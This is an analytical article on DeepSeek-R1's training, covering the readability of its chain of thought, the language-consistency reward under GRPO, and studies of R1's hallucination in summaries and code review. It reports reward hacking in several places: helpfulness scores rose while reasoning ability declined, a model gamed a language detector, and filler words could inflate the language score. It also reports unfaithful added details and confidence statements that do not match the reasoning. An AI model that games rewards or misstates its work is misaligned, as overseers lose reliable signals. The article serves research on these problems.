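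The benefit is also unknown, because none of the benchmarks measures how readable the chain of thought is. IF-Eval measures whether a response follows instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use another model to judge responses, but DeepSeek showed that model only the final summary. DeepSeek also published no stage-by-stage figures for language mixing or poor readability, the two faults this data was meant to correct.

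### What R1's reasoning is like to read

Marjanović and colleagues give the most detailed account of R1's chains of thought. They developed categories by reading the reasoning, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 400 examples, and then checked the labels themselves. The examples covered mathematics, misleading context, confusing sentences and harmful requests.

R1's reasoning usually follows the same pattern. It restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders that answer, often several times, in passages that start with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". It ends with a final answer and a statement of confidence. This is close to the structure DeepSeek wanted in the cold-start data, and readers who know the pattern can use it to navigate the reasoning.

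Each sentence is easy to follow, but there are a great many of them. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 must find the total. It soon gets the answer, 3, but then reconsiders three times what "half that much" refers to, reaching the same conclusion each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this *rumination* and found that verbatim repetition increased with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

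In a harder example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. Its first approach gives 720, which is correct. Later attempts give 240 and 480, and by the twentieth cycle it is still comparing methods. A reader can understand each attempt and still have trouble telling which one R1 is treating as correct. The line breaks don't always help, because they often don't match the steps of the argument.

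The problem gets worse as the reasoning gets longer. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and over 18,000 on the hardest. Marjanović's team also found that R1 occasionally produced incoherent text when its reasoning became very long. DeepSeek's filters targeted mixed languages, long paragraphs and repetitive text, but they evidently did not prevent long series of short, grammatical paragraphs that keep returning to the same point.

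### Whether the rewriting changed more than style

A sceptic could argue that DeepSeek made the reasoning sound better without changing how the model reaches its answers. The switch from "we" to "I" supports this view, since it does not affect whether a calculation is right. DeepSeek also writes that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. Marjanović and colleagues similarly caution against treating R1's human-like patterns as the model's own discovery, since data selection and SFT may have strongly influenced them.

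Style and method are hard to separate in SFT, though, because the model learns both from the same words. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on flawed chains of thought improved nearly as much as those trained in the usual way. Models also improved when they trained on problems they could already solve. The paper argues that this is because this kind of training teaches patterns of reasoning more than facts. If that applies to R1, DeepSeek's preference for examples with reflection and checking could have affected how R1 solves problems, while the change of pronoun probably did not.

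The same result is a reason to be cautious about treating R1's reasoning as an explanation. If flawed reasoning is nearly as useful for training as sound reasoning, good scores are weak evidence that the steps are sound. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on answers without reasoning could keep improving at a new task while losing the ability to produce a valid chain of thought. The effect depended heavily on whether the examples had an empty space for reasoning or none at all. DeepSeek's data also included some answers without reasoning, but DeepSeek does not say which format it used.

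Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Science News that he doubts the reasoning text corresponds to a step-by-step solution at all, even when producing it clearly helps the model. Outcome rewards reinforce the dead ends in a successful response along with the useful steps, so he thinks it is a mistake to infer that the model has learned a process.

DeepSeek tried to reward individual reasoning steps early in R1's development. Li and Chen write that it gave up because steps are hard to define and check, and because a model that scores them is open to reward hacking. Without such a reward, the most direct check on the reasoning was the review by annotators and V3. DeepSeek gives no figures for how often that review found faulty steps.

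The available evidence shows that DeepSeek made R1's reasoning easier to read, but not that the text reliably describes how R1 reaches its answers. DeepSeek warns that the first-person style may lead to "unwarranted trust". Peer reviewers had also raised the issue of human-like language, and Scientific American reports that DeepSeek toned down such language in its descriptions of the model.

The style can also mislead readers about R1's confidence. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often goes back over conclusions it has just described as certain, so they do not think its statements of confidence faithfully track its progress. Its doubts are just as hard to interpret. Near the start of the robe problem, which required it to halve 2 and add the result to 2, R1 wrote "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", although it solves about 80% of AIME questions.

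## The language-consistency reward: how it works and what it costs

DeepSeek's filters kept mixed-language reasoning out of R1's training examples. But RL can bring mixing back, because the model learns from new responses that no filter has checked. So DeepSeek also rewarded language consistency during RL.

### How DeepSeek calculates the reward

The language-consistency reward is a fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

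A chain of thought entirely in the target language scores 1, and one with 30 foreign words in every 100 scores 0.7. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't define the target language, which is presumably the language of the question, as it was when V3 translated reasoning for the cold-start data. It is also unclear how DeepSeek counts formulas and code, or how it divides Chinese text, which has no spaces, into words.

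DeepSeek adds this score directly to the other rewards for both reasoning and general questions. In the earlier example of four responses to the question about multiples, the mixed responses had the same advantages as the English ones. Suppose the target language is English and 30% of the words in each mixed response are Chinese.

| Response | Accuracy | Format | Language | Total reward | Advantage |
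|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 47, reasoning in English | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.25 |
| Ends in 47, reasoning in English and Chinese | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | +0.67 |
| Ends in 53, reasoning in English | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.67 |
| Ends in 53, reasoning in English and Chinese | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −1.25 |

The mean reward is 2.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Training still makes the correct mixed response more likely, but now favours the correct English one more strongly. If each reward is worth up to 1 point, a correct response can never score lower than a wrong one with the same format. At worst they tie, as when a correct answer reasoned entirely in Chinese and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English both get 2 points.

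The reward can also offset a gain in accuracy from mixing. In the earlier example with 16 responses, 4 of the 8 English responses and 6 of the 8 mixed ones were correct, so mixing raised the average accuracy reward by 0.25 and training favoured it. If 30% of the words in the mixed responses are Chinese, each of those responses loses 0.3 from the language reward, slightly more than the 0.25 gain. The average advantage becomes about +0.05 for the English responses and −0.05 for the mixed ones.

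On average, then, the reward discourages mixing only when the share of foreign words is larger than the gain in accuracy. If the mixed responses were only 5% Chinese and still correct 25 percentage points more often, training would still favour them. The reward therefore discourages long passages in the wrong language much more than a few foreign words that help the model reach the answer.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

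When all four responses to a question are correct, their rewards differ only because of language consistency. The rewards are then 3.0, 2.7, 3.0 and 2.7, and the advantages are +1 for the English responses and −1 for the mixed ones. The advantages would be the same if the mixed responses were only 2% Chinese, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks along with the differences between them.

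Suppose that all 16 responses in a group are correct, and that 15 are entirely in English while one contains a single Chinese word. That response gets an advantage of −3.87, however long it is, and each of the others gets +0.26. The language reward can therefore penalise an isolated switch heavily on an easy question, but hardly at all on a harder one where some answers are wrong. This suggests that the reward works best on questions the model already answers reliably, but DeepSeek does not report language consistency by question difficulty.

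The same thing happens when all the answers are wrong. The responses would have equal rewards without the language reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. The language reward makes their rewards differ, so training makes the wrong answers in consistent English more likely.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) examine the general problem of adding several rewards together before GRPO rescales them. If two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, even though the second response is better on one reward in the first case and on both in the second. They propose rescaling each reward separately and then adding the results.

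This solution may not suit the language reward. In the four-response example, rescaling the rewards separately gives each response +1 or −1 for accuracy and +1 or −1 for language. The correct English response totals +2, the wrong mixed one −2, and the other two 0, so a correct answer with some Chinese in its reasoning would score the same as a wrong answer in English. A developer could avoid this by giving language a smaller weight.

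The NVIDIA team's results on easy rewards are more relevant. The team trained small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, rewarding correct answers and responses of no more than 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to meet the limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps, but its accuracy fell at first. Training with ordinary GRPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55.4% to 50.2%. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

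Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. The AIME score was then 53.3% with ordinary GRPO and 57.7% with separate rescaling, although more responses exceeded the length limit. If DeepSeek had applied the same condition to the language-consistency reward, the total rewards in the four-response example would have been 3.0, 2.7, 1.0 and 1.0. The advantages would have been about +1.15, +0.83, −0.99 and −0.99, so a wrong answer would have gained nothing from consistent English.

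Keeping to one language is probably also easier to learn than solving competition problems, so DeepSeek's reward could have drawn training away from accuracy in a similar way. However, Liu and colleagues did not test a language reward, and a length limit conflicts more directly with accuracy because it leaves the model less room to work through a problem.

DeepSeek later stopped dividing by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean. With that formula, the four correct responses would get +0.15 and −0.15 instead of +1 and −1. The change does not reliably help when there are several rewards. In the NVIDIA team's tests on using software tools, a small model trained this way could not produce the required format at all.

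The rescaling may also matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning models, compares rescaling within each group, rescaling across a larger batch and no rescaling, and finds no significant difference in benchmark scores or the growth of response length. It does not report the effect on language consistency.

### DeepSeek's test of the reward

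DeepSeek measured the effect of the language-consistency reward in an ablation, running RL with and without it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models fine-tuned on R1's data.

Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Both runs scored about the same on a mathematics benchmark, but the run with the reward scored slightly lower on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek plots and describes these results without giving the size of either change.

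The fall in consistency is good evidence that clean examples alone do not prevent language mixing. DeepSeek writes that it gave the small model the same cold-start data as R1, but elsewhere says that it fine-tuned the model on the 800,000 examples from the second round of SFT. DeepSeek had filtered mixed languages out of both sets, so the model learned from single-language reasoning before RL, yet it still mixed languages more as RL continued.

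The evidence that the reward reduces performance is weaker. The small model has about 1% as many parameters as R1 and comes from a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek does not report how much the scores vary between repeated runs, so a slight drop on one coding benchmark could be due to chance. It also did not publish a version of R1 trained without the reward. DeepSeek did not test R1 itself, although Li and colleagues describe the experiment as showing a loss of accuracy in DeepSeek-R1.

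R1's stage scores can't show whether the reward limited the gains in reasoning. Dev2, the first model trained with the reward, did much better on AIME than Dev1, so RL still improved reasoning with the reward in place, but the gain might have been larger without it.

DeepSeek kept the reward despite the slight loss because it made the output more readable and matched what people prefer. The company does not report a study in which people compared the two versions.

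### The final RL stage

DeepSeek used the language-consistency reward again in the last stage of R1's training, which turned Dev3 into R1 over 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept most of the first stage's settings. If it also kept the batch size, the model produced about 870,000 responses in this stage, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training.

For reasoning questions, DeepSeek used the same rule-based rewards for accuracy and format as it had for R1-Zero. For general requests, it used two neural scorers:

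- **Helpfulness.** DeepSeek trained this scorer on 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order varied at random, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, so that the scorer would not simply learn to favour longer ones.
- **Safety.** DeepSeek trained this scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

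DeepSeek introduced the general requests and the neural scorers only in the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The model learned to produce responses that the scorers rated highly, while its ability to reason declined. In the example DeepSeek published, the helpfulness reward kept rising as performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek had avoided neural scorers when training R1-Zero because of this risk.

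The helpfulness scorer received only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety scorer checked the whole response, but only for harmful content. The language-consistency reward was therefore the only one in this stage that made the chain of thought easier to read, apart from the format reward for putting it between the right markers.

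The language reward's influence on general requests is hard to judge because DeepSeek does not give the range of the neural scores, while the language score runs from 0 to 1. If helpfulness scores differ by several points between responses, a few foreign words would make little difference to the total.

DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 in this stage, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. A lower temperature makes unlikely words rarer, including stray words from another language, so the change may have reduced mixing independently of the reward.

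A later result makes this more plausible. For V3.2, DeepSeek used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, and applied the same exclusions when updating the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this combination "effectively preserves language consistency during RL training". DeepSeek still used a language-consistency reward for V3.2's reasoning and agent tasks.

### Language rewards at other laboratories

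Other developers have addressed the same problem with different rewards. Mistral found that RL on mathematics and code often produced responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, which it considered coherent but undesirable for users. *FEVO* (2025) describes a language reward for models that answer financial questions, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one for a family of general reasoning models from NVIDIA.

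| Source | When the reward or penalty applies | Size | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | In proportion to target-language words in the chain of thought | 0 to 1 | Accuracy and format for reasoning questions, neural scores for general ones |
| *Magistral* | The question, reasoning and answer are all in the same language | +0.1 | 0.1 for correct format, 0.9 for a correct answer |
| *FEVO* | Neither Chinese nor English makes up a set share of the response | −0.5 | 2.0 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one |
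| *Nemotron-Cascade* | The question is in English but the response contains other languages | Lowest score in the batch, minus 10 | Score from a neural scorer |

These rewards discourage different things. In FEVO's scheme, a model can reason in English about a Chinese question without penalty, as long as English makes up enough of the response. Mistral wanted its model to reason in the user's language, so it translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages for training. It removed formulas and code from the response, then ran a language classifier on each part. Such a classifier identifies the main language, so it may miss a few foreign words.

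NVIDIA's penalty is the strictest. Its neural scores have no upper or lower limit, so a fixed penalty might be too small to matter. Suppose three English responses score 3, 2 and 1, and a fourth contains some Chinese. The fourth gets 1 − 10 = −9. With the formula used for R1, the advantages would be about +0.78, +0.57, +0.36 and −1.71, so even the worst English response becomes more likely. The rule could also penalise good answers, such as a response that contains Chinese because the user asked in English how to say "thank you" in Chinese.

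A reward for the whole response is also open to reward hacking. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that combines a yes-or-no language check with a stronger model's score for how well the reasoning matches English reasoning. The resulting text often contained Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the check. The paper concludes that the model had learned to satisfy the language detector while relying on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning.

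DeepSeek's reward is less prone to this problem because every foreign word lowers the score. But a model could still raise its score by adding words in the target language instead of removing foreign ones. If 30 of the 100 words in a chain of thought are Chinese and the target language is English, it scores 0.7, and adding 200 words of English filler raises the score to 0.9. R1's reasoning is long and repetitive, but there is no evidence that the language reward caused this.

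### The effect on accuracy outside DeepSeek

Mistral reports that its reward minimized language switching while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. It did not publish scores for a version trained without the reward, but it tested the finished model, Magistral Medium, on AIME 2024 in seven languages, with all the reasoning in the language of the question.

The model scored 73.6% in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in the other six languages, with the lowest score in Chinese. Mistral suggests the language constraint may be responsible for the gap, but it also notes that the model it started from scored lower in other languages by roughly as much, which suggests that much of the gap existed before the language reward was applied.

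Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *R3S*. They trained three small models on mathematics problems, once with a reward for accuracy alone and once with an extra 0.1 for reasoning in the language of the question, following Mistral. They tested the models in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table gives average accuracy on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, with their own method in the last column.

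| Starting model | Accuracy reward only | With Mistral's language reward | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.9% | 32.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

The language reward lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points, far more than the slight loss DeepSeek reports. But with the accuracy reward alone, these models reasoned almost entirely in English whatever the language of the question, whereas R1-Zero mixed languages. The loss therefore mainly shows how much worse they were at reasoning in the other five languages, and is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when occasional English words are removed from its Chinese reasoning.

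R3S recovered much of the loss, and all of it for the largest model. It trains the model to translate English problems, then to solve the translations in the new language. When every attempt at a translated problem fails, the model tries again with the opening of its own correct English solution as a hint. Over 99% of the reasoning was still in the language of the question. This suggests that a language requirement may reduce performance at first, but much less once the model has practiced enough in that language.

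Results for the smallest model also show what happens when a language reward is too small. After training with the extra 0.1, it answered 38.9% of the Korean questions correctly, but practically none of those correct answers came with reasoning in Korean. Three other RL methods did make it reason in Korean, but it then scored only 20% to 26%. The accuracy gained by reasoning in English thus appears to have outweighed the lost 0.1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same arithmetic applies to Thai, and there the model did switch to Thai. DeepSeek's reward is much harder to outweigh, since reasoning entirely in the wrong language loses a full point.

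### Whether language mixing helps a model reason

Mixing could be a harmless by-product of training, in which case a language reward should barely lower accuracy. Or the foreign words could help the model reason, and removing them would make it less accurate. Li and colleagues, whose counts of language switches appeared earlier, tested these possibilities directly.

Their comparison of training stages is clearer for Alibaba's Qwen models than for DeepSeek's. On Chinese questions, the base model and its chat version mixed languages in fewer than 15% of responses. The figure was 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with RL on checkable answers, and 29.2% for the later QwQ-32B. Li's team concludes that this kind of RL increases mixing, and suggests that Alibaba may have added a language constraint to the later model.

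The team then tested the effect on accuracy by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from switching languages. At each step, a program blocked all tokens from the unwanted language but allowed formulas. On the Chinese version of MATH500, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 questions. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0017).

On a second set of questions, however, the model did better when it could write only in Chinese. This set, Gaokao Cloze, contains 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found language mixing harmed a smaller model's reasoning on logic puzzles.

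A language reward would probably lower accuracy less than blocking tokens did on MATH500. Blocking tokens takes away a word just as the model is about to use it, and the model has not been trained to continue without it. A model trained with a language reward can learn other ways to express the same step. Li's team acknowledges that blocking tokens may itself lower performance.

The model's stronger language also differs between the two sets of questions. Without any blocking, QwQ-32B-Preview answered 92.6% of MATH500 questions correctly in English and 90.6% in Chinese. On Gaokao Cloze, it scored 84.3% in English and 87.7% in Chinese. Switching to English therefore helped where the model was stronger in English and hurt where it was stronger in Chinese. This suggests that the benefit comes from using the stronger language rather than from mixing itself. Magistral and the models in the R3S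 experiments also scored lower when they had to reason in languages other than English, which fits this explanation.

Li's team also compared the final answers with and without individual switches. It labelled 2,670 cases from Gaokao Cloze, including some in which it had forced the model to switch. About 76% of the switches did not affect whether the answer was correct, 14% turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and 10% did the reverse. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since altering any word affects everything the model writes afterwards. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how often this happens.

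The researchers used these labels to train a small network that predicts whether a switch will help. When the network controlled the switching, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. The gains varied considerably across five divisions of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. The best result on AIME 2024 was a gain of 3.3 points, or one question out of 30.

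The switches also suggest a mixture of causes. The English word "undefined" is more precise than the usual Chinese equivalents and takes one token instead of two, so switching to it could help. Ending a Chinese response with the English heading "Final Answer" is more likely a habit from the training examples. QwQ-32B-Preview also sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

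The evidence suggests that most mixing is a by-product and that a small part of it is useful, mainly when the model is weaker in the language of the question. Li and colleagues describe mixing as a potentially deliberate strategy, but their results don't require this explanation, because RL would reinforce foreign words that happen to appear in correct responses, whether or not those words helped.

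The language reward probably reduced R1's accuracy only slightly, with the largest drop on Chinese questions, since the model hardly ever mixes languages when answering in English. This is an inference from other models. The only loss DeepSeek reports was in coding, which Li's team did not test.

### What the reward does not measure

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the target language, regardless of how often the language changes. For example, a 1,000-word Chinese chain of thought with one English word in each of 10 sentences would change language 20 times and score 0.99. A chain of the same length with a single 200-word English passage would change language only twice but score 0.80. The first chain gets the higher reward, although a reader who knows no English might miss an important term in each of those 10 sentences.

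This may partly explain the odd result in Li's count, where R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language than R1-Zero did but switched languages far more often. A reader might care more about how often it switches than about the share.

The reward also gives clear and confusing reasoning the same score if both are in the same language. For the question about multiples, a model might write "33, 20. So 53. Wait, 6. Or 15? No, 6. 47." This scores 1.0 for language, the same as a full explanation of why the 6 multiples of 15 must be subtracted. R1's repeated attempts at the round-table problem would also score 1.0.

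DeepSeek filtered Dev2's output to deal with its other readability problems. In the final RL stage, it could have used a neural scorer to judge whether the reasoning was clear, but this would have risked more reward hacking.

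## Hallucination in the first DeepSeek-R1

No reward in R1's training directly measured whether a response stayed within the text a user supplied. A summary could contain an invented detail and still be well formatted, helpful and in the right language. Within weeks of R1's release, Vectara reported that about one in seven of the model's summaries contained unsupported content.

### How Vectara tests summaries

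Vectara gives each model the same short passages and asks it to summarise each one concisely, using only the information in that passage. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that the passages come from sources such as BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. The median passage is about 217 words long, and a quarter have 42 words or fewer. Vectara left out explicit material that models might refuse to summarise.

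A small detection model called HHEM then compares each summary with its passage and scores it from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way.

One of the passages introduces Weekly Idol and names the show's two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. R1's summary named the same hosts and called it a "South Korean television show". The passage doesn't mention the country, so Vectara classes "South Korean" as a hallucination even though it is true. The rate counts summaries rather than individual statements, so a summary with one added adjective can count as much as one that is entirely invented.

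### R1 compared with V3

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives results from two methods, HHEM and Google's FACTS. In FACTS, large language models judge whether a response is faithful to its source. Vectara used three judges and reported results for each pair.

| Scoring method | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| FACTS with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% |
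| FACTS with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% |
| FACTS with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% |

R1 did worse than V3 by every method, but the gap was 10.4 percentage points with HHEM and only 1.1 to 1.4 points with FACTS. The percentages suggest a set of about 1,000 passages. If so, HHEM flagged roughly 100 more summaries from R1 than from V3, and the FACTS judges flagged 11 to 14 more. Chance can't explain the HHEM gap, but it could explain a good part of the FACTS gap. The three FACTS results also share judges, so they don't independently confirm one another.

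Vectara also reported median HHEM scores of 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so a typical summary from either model was faithful. R1's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.06 for V3. Vectara suggests that R1 produced many borderline cases.

The numbers do not fit that suggestion well. If the flagged 14.3% had all scored just under 0.5 and the rest about 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 0.14. The reported 0.23 is more likely if the flagged summaries averaged around 0.3, well below the 0.5 threshold. V3's reported standard deviation is too low to fit its other figures, since a mean of 0.92 with 3.9% of scores below 0.5 requires at least 0.08. At least one of these figures must be a mistake or come from a different set of scores, so it seems unwise to conclude much from them.

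Tamber's team, which includes several Vectara employees, tested HHEM on four datasets of summaries that people had checked. HHEM's balanced accuracy was 65.8%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt, which had found a smaller gap between R1 and V3, was the better detector on these datasets, at 76.6%. Vectara's next study suggests why HHEM may still have been better for R1's summaries.

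### What R1 added to its summaries

In the follow-up, Vectara randomly picked 50 pairs of summaries where HHEM had flagged one model's summary of a passage but not the other's, and had five people check them. They marked some hallucinations as benign, meaning that the passage doesn't contain the added statement but general knowledge supports it, as with "South Korean".

| Summaries | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
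| Checked | 50 | 50 |
| Hallucinated | 46 | 19 |
| Benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and benign cases account for 26 of the 27. In this sample, R1 was hardly more likely than V3 to write something a reader would object to.

These counts do not give overall hallucination rates, because Vectara chose pairs in which HHEM judged the two summaries differently, and in most of them HHEM must have flagged R1's summary. Vectara warns that this selection may have inflated the share of R1's hallucinations that were benign (72%).

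The review also shows that HHEM missed many of V3's hallucinations. Vectara reports that HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. If both figures refer to the same 50 pairs, HHEM flagged at most 10 of V3's summaries and missed at least 12 of the 19 that the annotators marked as hallucinated. V3's rate of 3.9% is therefore probably too low, and the ratio of nearly four to one between the models is probably too high.

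Language models did much worse as judges of R1's summaries. With the FACTS prompt, they agreed with the annotators on only 17% of the summaries. A judge that passed every summary would have agreed on 8%, so these judges were missing most of the benign additions. Asking them to check each sentence separately raised agreement to 78%. Tamber and colleagues found a similar weakness in a judge that was given human annotations of other summaries of the same article. It still classed 50 of 84 benign cases as consistent with the source.

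HHEM flags many of R1's benign additions as hallucinations, while the FACTS judges mostly don't, which explains much of the difference between 14.3% and 3–4%.

Whether these additions should count as hallucinations depends on how the summary will be used. In another of Vectara's examples, police find "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", and R1's summary calls it a cannabis grow house. Most readers of a news digest would welcome the clarification, but not a lawyer who needs to know what the police actually said. Someone who sees only the summary also can't tell which details came from the passage and which came from the model's memory, which may be wrong or out of date.

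Vectara has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells hallucination detection and a service for answering questions from a company's own documents. In its follow-up, Vectara recommends HHEM over language-model judges and invites readers to sign up. It also ran the human review and does not report how often the annotators agreed or whether they knew which model had written each summary. Still, the finding that R1 hallucinates more than V3 doesn't depend on HHEM alone, since the FACTS judges and the annotators also found more hallucination in R1.

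### Longer answers and code review

R1's additions to summaries are mostly true, but it makes more false statements than V3 in some other kinds of writing. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compares the two models on six benchmarks that require long factual answers. R1 had lower factual precision on all six, meaning that a smaller share of its claims was correct. It also gave less detail than V3, so its extra mistakes did not come from saying more.

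This qualifies the earlier conclusion from SimpleQA, where R1 did better than V3. R1 seems more accurate than V3 on short factual questions but less accurate in long answers. One possible reason, which neither test examined, is that R1 can check the single fact in a short answer repeatedly in its chain of thought, but may never check the dozens of facts in a long one.

The evidence from code review concerns R1-0528, the May 2025 update, not the first R1. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024) began the experiments for *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* in December 2023 and later added R1-0528. They gave models 534 source files in which human reviewers had found security defects, and asked them to identify each defect's type and location and suggest a fix. They then examined the two best models' responses by hand.

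| | R1-0528 | GPT-4 (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with any hallucination | 36.45% | 20.19% |
| Conflict with the given code | 31.81% | 6.25% |
| Contradiction of established facts | 2.39% | 10.13% |
| Invented or groundless claims | 4.11% | 5.62% |

Most of R1-0528's hallucinations contradicted the code it was given, such as wrong line numbers or function names that did not match the file. A wrong line number sends a developer to the wrong place. R1-0528 made fewer errors about general facts than GPT-4, so here too it was weaker at keeping to a given text than at recalling what it had learned.

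The comparison is uneven because the two models had different prompts and GPT-4 was a version from May 2024. R1-0528 usually cited specific lines, while GPT-4 often gave a range or no location, so GPT-4 had fewer details to get wrong. R1-0528 also performed better, matching the reviewers' defect exactly in 9.61% of responses, against 5.30% for GPT-4.

*Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*, by Liu, Lu and Wei, however, reports that R1 hallucinated least of six reasoning models when asked 50 questions about set books from the Chinese school curriculum. The test, run in about April 2025, included no ordinary chat model, so it does not show whether R1 hallucinates more than V3.

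### Whether reasoning itself is the cause

Vectara's leaderboard at first suggested that reasoning makes models less faithful. In all four pairs Vectara compared, the reasoning model had a higher HHEM hallucination rate than its ordinary counterpart.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8% |
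| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% |

The increases at OpenAI and Google are less than one percentage point, and the FACTS judges instead rated OpenAI's o1 slightly more faithful than GPT-4o. Evidently, a model can learn to reason without an increase anywhere near as large as R1's.

Vectara then put R1's chain of thought for each passage into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary from it. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

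If R1's chain of thought were full of unsupported details, V3 would probably have copied some of them, so the result is evidence that R1's reasoning text is not the source of the problem. The additions more likely arise when R1 turns its reasoning into a summary. The chains of thought may still have contained additions that V3 left out, which Vectara could have checked by scoring the chains. The fall to 1.5% is large enough to be convincing, but the fall from 3.9% to 3.3% is only about six summaries in 1,000 and is better read as no increase than as an improvement.

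However, the experiment changed only V3's prompt. V3 had not been through R1's training, so the result provides little evidence about whether training a model to reason makes it less faithful. The reverse experiment, in which R1 writes summaries with an empty chain of thought, would be more informative. If R1 still added details, the cause would have to be its training, not the act of reasoning. Vectara does not report such a test.

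Vectara hypothesizes that R1 hallucinates because it "overhelps", adding information that seems relevant even when told to keep to the passage. Vectara suggests that R1's training may be responsible.

R1's training could plausibly have led to overhelping. In the final RL stage, the helpfulness scorer could have given a higher score to a summary that identifies Weekly Idol as South Korean, and no other reward would have penalised the addition. But nobody has tested this, and QwQ-32B-Preview's hallucination rate of 16.1% suggests that the cause may not be specific to DeepSeek's training method.

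### Research on reinforcement learning as a cause

There is good evidence that RL can make models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For example, if the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0.

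Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard RL reduced models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80% in some cases. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored it, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This may help explain false answers to questions, but R1 was not guessing at an answer when it added "South Korean" to a summary.

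Researchers disagree more about which stage of training is responsible. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, which is a larger and easier set of factual questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models before and after reasoning training.

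| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | SFT and RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

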